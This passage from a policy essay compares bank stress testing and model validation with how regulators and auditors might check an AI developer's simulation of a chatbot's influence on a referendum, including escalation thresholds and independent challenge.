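Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limit to policymakers, whereas the developer in the referendum case picked its own. They also found that all five industries they surveyed, including finance, use a mixture of probability estimates and firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For chatbots, one such guarantee might be that they never give a false polling date.

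They warn that the opacity of current AI systems makes strong guarantees difficult. A narrow guarantee may still be possible if ordinary software outside the model enforces it, for example by replacing any answer about polling dates with the official one. Nobody could write a similar filter for a rule like "don't be unfairly persuasive".

### Nothing that works like capital

The lack of a unit is one of three reasons Nagaraj and Lee give for thinking that AI has no equivalent of capital. Another is that safeguards are not interchangeable. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whether the loss comes from mortgages or fraud. Human reviewers can stop some harmful actions, and a cap on users can limit how far the effects of the rest spread, but nobody can say how many extra reviewers would make up for a missing cap.

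Their last reason is that some harm is irreversible. A company cannot recall leaked data the way a bank can replace lost money. They conclude that only prevention works against such harm, and they prove that, in their model, no amount of spending on detection and repair is enough. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action in time, which is much of what makes the harm irreversible.

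A correction can undo a chatbot's influence on a vote only before voting day, a date known in advance. If a chatbot misleads a voter in March about a referendum in May, the voter may read a correction in April, but a correction in June is too late. A plan to monitor the chatbot and fix problems as they appear could therefore be reasonable a year before a vote and almost worthless in the final week.

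Like a bank's capital, the safety margin in the EU's code allows for model error, but it doesn't absorb the resulting harm. If a bank has $5 billion more capital than it needs and its model underestimates losses by $3 billion, shareholders absorb the extra losses and depositors lose nothing. If the developer's simulation underestimates the shift by 0.3 points, a 0.3-point margin keeps the shift from exceeding the threshold, but voters still experience the whole shift.

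A developer could also set money aside, perhaps as insurance or a deposit that it would forfeit if its chatbot distorted a vote. The money might pay for a second referendum, but mainly it would give the company's owners a reason to want accurate estimates, as capital does for a bank's shareholders. Before the developer forfeited the money, though, a court would have to decide how many votes the chatbot had changed, which is the same measurement problem that makes the simulation hard to check.

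### When other people bear the harm

A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, but an AI developer's shareholders lose nothing directly when its chatbot shifts a referendum. The people affected include voters who have never used the chatbot and cannot protect themselves by switching to another one. Investors may sell a bank's shares after a bad stress test, but they have little reason to react to a simulation in which a developer's chatbot shifts a referendum unless they expect a fine or a ban.

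This makes a consequence imposed from outside more important for AI than for banks, but such a consequence is also harder to design for AI. The Microsoft series that includes Judge's study places bank stress testing alongside cybersecurity, as a field where tests may serve more to produce useful insights than to trigger enforcement. That describes the Bank of England's exploratory exercises better than the Fed's annual test, which feeds into a formula. An AI regulator should probably start with the exploratory kind, because a formula would rely heavily on an estimate nobody has checked.

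But if nothing at all follows from a bad result, the threshold is decoration. The regulator could fix the next step in advance without fixing a penalty:

| Highest result from any version of the simulation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 points | Ordinary review, with other evidence still required |
| 0.5 to 1 point | Experiments on people before a full release |
| Above 1 point | The same experiments, and a limited release until the regulator agrees to more |

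In the referendum case, Mensah's 1.3 points would lead to the limited release. The regulator would not have to prove that her version was right, just as the Fed did not have to prove that JPMorgan's trading model was wrong before raising its multiplier.

A regulator also needs ways to act on bad results. Judge (2020) argues in *Stress Testing During Times of War* that stress tests during a crisis are viable only if regulators have the tools to deal with what they find. Suppose a regulator learns two weeks before a referendum that a chatbot with 40 million users may be moving the result by three points. If its only choices are to keep quiet or ban a popular product mid-campaign, it may regret having checked. It would need milder options, such as making the chatbot show both campaigns' official arguments.

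Even a mild step by an agency that judged AI's influence on referendums would look partisan to the side gaining votes. Central banks have some independence from elected politicians, and this agency would need at least as much, because the government often campaigns for one side.

The nearest equivalent of the Fed's loan records would be a government file of what millions of citizens had told a chatbot about their politics, which could do more harm than the chatbot. A safer arrangement would let approved researchers run their analyses on the developer's computers and take away only totals. They could count how often users asked about the referendum and how often the chatbot favoured one side, though they would learn little about how those users later voted.

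Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in AI risk management by whether scientists disagree, new practices clash with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what everyone already recommends. The shortage of outcomes for backtesting is mainly a scientific problem, while the lack of capital clashes with how banks manage risk. But developers could keep inventories and submit to independent review now, since neither requires a new discovery.

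### What the gap in the bank guidance means

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so it offers a bank no guidance on validating depositors simulated with a language model. It might still cover a simulation with hand-written rules if the simulation was complex and applied economic or statistical theory. A developer that advertised its language-model voters as meeting bank standards could therefore only mean the 2011 guidance or a foreign rule such as Canada's. Nagaraj and Lee also used the 2011 version in their comparison, which they published four months after SR 26-2.

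The exclusion weakens any argument from the authority of bank supervisors, who have the most experience of checking other people's models but have not yet said how they would check language models. It does not show that the old checks fail on these models. Mensah's test needed no special guidance, because she only replaced one part and ran the simulation again.

### Who could challenge a developer now?

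Effective challenge requires incentive, competence and influence, and the outsiders that six companies have promised to bring in might have all three. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that includes independent audits, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The article also reports that President Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical and sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

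The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

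The promised controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The published commitments do not mention persuasion or elections, so an auditor could do everything they require without examining a simulation of voters.

The auditors' incentives are also a concern, because the developers will hire them. Before 2008, the banks that turned mortgages into securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch to another agency. Many securities with top ratings later collapsed. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry. Failing that, a contract could at least let the auditor publish its disagreements and bar the developer from dismissing it during a review.

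A developer's own safety staff know its systems better than any auditor, but they depend on the developer for their jobs. Suppose Iyer, who built RV-3, tells Mensah about an earlier version that gave 1.1 points, and the developer fires her for sharing confidential information. She replies that helping the challenger was part of her job. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the developer was protecting a trade secret or hiding a bad result.

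A company has good reasons to protect some information, but its staff cannot help a challenger if they are unsure what they may say. A written agreement on what they can share, with someone outside the company to settle disputes, would protect both sides. Banks already have part of this, because examiners can see confidential documents and worried employees can speak to them.

University researchers are more independent, and several of their experiments on simulated people show that they have the skill. But they usually lack access to a developer's code, and the developer can ignore their findings. Rival developers have the skill and an incentive to find faults, but also an incentive to exaggerate them.

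No single group has everything a challenge needs, so several would probably have to work together. In the referendum case, a rival company could supply the replacement voter model, university researchers could run it, and a regulator could decide what the developer must do about the result. The EU's AI Office could support this with its existing powers to demand documents and corrective measures. In the United States, a challenger like Mensah would generally need the developer to agree to give her access.
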